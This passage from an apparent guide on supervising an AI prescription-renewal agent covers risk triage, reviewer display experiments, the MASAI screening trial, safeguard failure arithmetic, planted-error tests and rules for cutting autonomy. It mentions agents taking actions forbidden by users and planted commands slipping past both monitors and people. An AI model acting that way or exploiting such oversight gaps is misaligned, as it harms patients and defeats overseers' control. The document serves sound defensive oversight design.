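IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that sells automation software, sorted its own IT requests before it let an agent handle them. For each type of request, staff asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits some of them. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

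The questions are sensible, but the answers can be too optimistic. For example, Dayos counts requests for access as fully reversible. The company can withdraw access it granted by mistake, but the person will still know what they read in the meantime.

People may also disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one judged 87 of 125 actions safe, while the cautious one judged 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more closely, but a service shouldn't leave whoever is on duty to decide which actions are risky. Clinicians can agree on the risk categories in advance, and ordinary software can then apply them.

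#### What the reviewer sees

Hossain and colleagues also tested how much the display matters. They showed each of 80 volunteers one of four displays and asked them to approve or refuse 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
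| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people per display, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When a violation involved several intermediate steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with either display. The volunteers met far more violations than a clinician would, so clinicians may approve a larger share of forbidden actions in real work.

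For a renewal, the display might show the laboratory's own report with its date, the latest dispensing record and the patient's answers in the patient's words. Ordinary software, not the agent, would fetch each item. A single sentence could connect them: "This order continues the full dose of metformin, and the last kidney test was nine months ago." If the software found no test, the sentence would have to include that fact, because a confident summary that left it out would encourage the automation bias it was meant to prevent.

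#### Time and authority

Better evidence takes longer to read. The best display in the experiment doubled the time per decision compared with the short description. If a fuller display also doubled the two minutes assumed for each renewal, the service would need twice as many reviewers or would have to send them half as many orders.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This takes still more time, but it lets them form a judgment that the agent hasn't influenced. They also recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving an order and that managers drop targets that reward speed. A clinician who has to clear 240 orders by the end of the day has a reason not to look for problems.

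AWS recommends setting a time limit for reviewers to respond, after which the system alerts another reviewer and normally blocks the action. For prescriptions, the limit should depend on how many tablets the patient has left and how dangerous a gap in treatment would be. Reviewers also need the authority to stop more than the order they are reviewing. A clinician who sees the same strange error twice in a morning should be able to halt all renewals of that medicine without first asking a manager.

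#### Planted errors

Airport security already tests its reviewers with planted errors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that add recorded images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of real bags. Many countries require such systems, partly because real threats are rare. Airports use the results to identify screeners who miss too many threats. But some of the images look artificial, which can make the test less useful.

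Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is weak evidence about a reviewer, so a service could also limit the whole group's total misses. If reviewers normally miss 40% of planted orders, a limit of 50 misses in 100 would catch a serious decline without causing many false alarms. They would have only about a 3% chance of reaching the limit at their normal rate, but would almost certainly reach it if their miss rate rose to 60%.

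### Breast screening in Sweden

The best test of concentrating human attention on risky cases is the Swedish MASAI trial in breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but the trial used AI to select which mammograms needed two readers. The AI scored images and marked suspicious areas but took no action itself, so it was not an agent.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used AI to score each screening examination from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In earlier studies of the same software, 87 to 90% of the cancers detected by screening were in the highest-scoring tenth of examinations. The radiologists could see the score, but they read each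 image before looking at any marks the AI had added. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

The trial had a safety check after 80,000 women had taken part. To pass, screening with AI had to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women, a minimum the researchers had set in advance. It found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the group without AI. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group (46,345 compared with 83,231).

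*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover almost 106,000 women. The researchers compared how many women in each group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, which can mean that the radiologists missed it. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% reduction could be due to chance, and the data are compatible with an increase of up to 18%. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI procedure narrowly passed. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and was no more likely to raise a false alarm.

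The trial had fewer radiologists read the low-risk images and had the AI mark suspicious areas in the riskier ones, so some of the improvement may have come from the marks rather than the allocation of work. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) lists further limits: the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in a single country, and its radiologists were fairly experienced.

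MASAI differs from the renewal agent's case mainly in that at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial supports going from two readers to one for low-risk cases, but not from one to none. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists did. But that program reads only one kind of image, so the result can't show that an agent's low-risk prescriptions need no reviewer.

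### Calculating the combined effect

Assume that the example agent proposes a seriously harmful order once in every 1,000 renewals. An interlock misses 10% of these orders, and a reviewer misses 40% of those that remain. The 40% is the share of excessive actions that people approved one by one in Yan's experiment, and nobody has measured the figure for clinicians supervising an agent. The other figures are invented. If the safeguards fail independently, the rate of serious harm is

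1/1,000 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 in 100,000

which is four times the target. With an interlock that misses only 1%, it falls to 4 in a million and meets the target.

Independence is the weak point. A missing kidney test, for instance, can mislead the agent, the interlock and the reviewer together. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *i* and *r* the shares of errors that the interlock and the reviewer miss, and *s* the share of errors that always escape both because of a common cause. The rate of serious harm is then

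*e* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *i* × *r*)

If *s* is 5%, the rate is about 5 in 100,000, even with the better interlock, and the service fails again.

The table compares several arrangements, assuming that a reviewer takes two minutes per order and works eight hours a day. The last row also assumes that staff can identify a group of orders that makes up 10% of the total but includes 80% of the harmful ones.

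| Safeguards | Serious harms per million renewals (target: at most 10) | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 |
| Interlock misses 10%, people review every order | 40 | 42 |
| Interlock misses 1%, people review every order | 4 | 42 |
| The same, but 5% of errors escape both | 54 | 42 |
| Interlock misses 1%, nobody reviews | 10 | 0 |
| Interlock misses 1%, people review a random tenth | 9.4 | 4 |
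| Interlock misses 1%, people review the riskiest tenth | 5.2 | 4 |

Reviewing the riskiest tenth achieves most of what reviewing everything does, with about four reviewers instead of 42. Reviewing a random tenth achieves very little, although it is useful for finding unexpected kinds of error.

The reviewers would rarely see a real error. With the better interlock, if all 42 reviewed every order between them, one harmful order would reach the group about every ten days, so each reviewer would see one about every 420 working days. If four people reviewed only the riskiest tenth of orders, each would see one about every 50 working days. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so the assumed 40% miss rate may be too low in both cases. Nearly all the errors these reviewers saw would be in planted orders.

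The 1% miss rate assumed for the interlock is also optimistic, because it requires fixed rules to recognise 99% of the agent's dangerous errors. If one in 20 of those errors is a matter of judgment, such as dismissing a patient's tiredness as unimportant, the interlock will miss at least 5% of them, however well engineers build it. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues tested let through about 12% of the forbidden effects.

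#### When both safeguards miss the same errors

With the better interlock and a 40% reviewer miss rate, the service meets its target only if no more than about 0.6% of errors escape both safeguards through a common cause. Real safeguards may not be that independent. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the share that got past both the automatic check and the person was about one percentage point higher than independent failures would produce. If 1% of errors in the example escaped both safeguards through a common cause, the rate of harm would rise to 14 per million, which is over the limit.

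More reviewers barely help if 5% of errors escape both safeguards. The interlock alone then leaves about 60 serious harms per million renewals, and 42 reviewers reduce that only to 54. Removing the common cause of these shared errors works much better. Suppose nine in ten of them occur because the record contains no recent kidney test. If the interlock referred every such request to a clinician who obtained a test, shared errors would fall from 5% to 0.5%, and serious harms would fall to about 9 per million. That just meets the target without extra reviewers to check the agent's orders, though the clinicians who arrange the tests would have more work.

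Multiplying the failure rates can also make it seem, wrongly, that the service needs less testing. By the rule of three, testers would need to see 300 errors with no escape to show that at most 1% of the agent's errors escape both safeguards. If the agent makes one error in 1,000 renewals, that takes 300,000 renewals, as many as testing the target directly. Planting 300 errors is faster, but testers can plant only the kinds they already know about.

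### Running the service

#### Monitoring and incident reports

Serious harms are too rare, and come to light too slowly, to give an early warning. At 4 per million renewals, one would occur about every 25 days, and staff might not learn of it for weeks. Blocked orders provide much more information, because with the agent and the better interlock assumed above, the interlock would stop about ten harmful orders a day. By chance alone, it would stop 20 or more on only about one day in 300, so a count that high is a reason to investigate the same day.

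The number may also fall because the interlock has stopped working. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before release to check that the restrictions work. The service could repeat this test every day after release, using a fictional patient and a dummy pharmacy address.

When something goes wrong, investigators need to know what the agent did, what the interlock checked and what the reviewer saw. AWS recommends recording who reviewed each action, when they received it and what they decided. ASD suggests prioritising incidents in which a safeguard stopped an action or a person refused it. These incidents expose a weakness in the agent without anyone being harmed.

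Pan and colleagues recommend FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system), a long-established engineering routine. Staff report each failure, find its cause, correct it and check that the correction worked. Reports also need a count of how often the agent ran, because incident counts alone can mislead. If the agent renewed one medicine 50,000 times with ten incidents and another 1,000 times with two, the second medicine's incident rate is ten times as high.

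#### Changes to the model

Pan and colleagues treat every change to an AI system, including changes the system makes to itself, as a repair that might have introduced a new fault. The service should therefore keep using the old version's outputs while the new version runs silently on the same requests. It should compare the kinds of errors the two versions make as well as the number, because a new version with fewer errors may make more of the kind that the interlock can't detect.

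A new model can also change how many errors the reviewers miss. It might explain its decisions more persuasively, so the service should repeat the planted-error test with orders in the new model's style.

#### Keeping people able to take over

A fallback to clinicians works only if there are enough of them. With four reviewers at two minutes per order, the service can handle 960 requests a day. If the agent stopped, the other 9,000 would join a queue each day. A week's emergency supply would give the service time to find more staff, but only for medicines that are safe to continue for another week. An organisation that saves money by cutting its reviewers from 42 to four should arrange backup reviewers and include their cost in its comparison.

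These people also need practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the whole task without AI and move between assisted and unassisted work. A service could also switch the agent off for a morning, with extra clinicians on hand, to find out how quickly the queue grows. The exercise would reveal problems such as expired passwords or forgotten procedures before a real breakdown did.

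#### When to widen or withdraw the agent's autonomy

ASD recommends extending an agent's autonomy in stages and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce its role. It also recommends rules that automatically cut the agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Without automatic cuts, a fault that affects ten patients a day could continue until the next committee meeting. The rules below are illustrative and use the figures worked out above.

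| What staff or software find | What happens |
|---|---|
| A forbidden test order gets past the interlock | The agent stops sending orders, and requests go to clinicians |
| The interlock blocks 20 or more orders in a day | Clinicians approve all orders for the affected medicines until staff find the cause |
| Reviewers miss 50 or more of the last 100 planted orders | The service adds reviewers or breaks, and the agent refers the riskiest medicines |
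| Referred patients run out of medicine before a clinician replies | The service brings in more clinicians, and the agent takes no new kinds of request |
| Someone changes the model, prompt or a tool | The new version runs silently while the old one continues |

The service should set these limits before it starts, while nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. Someone who doesn't gain from the agent's success should decide when to restore or extend its autonomy.

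Widening the agent's authority requires stronger evidence than narrowing it, because a mistaken restriction mostly causes delay and extra work, while a mistaken extension can injure patients before anyone notices. The evidence must also come from the medicines in question. A thousand safe renewals of cholesterol tablets don't show that the agent can safely renew a drug that prevents clots. For rarely used medicines, the service may never collect enough evidence. At 100 renewals a day for a group of medicines, it would need more than eight years to reach 300,000. Unless fixed rules can cover nearly all the dangers of those medicines, a clinician should continue to approve their renewals.
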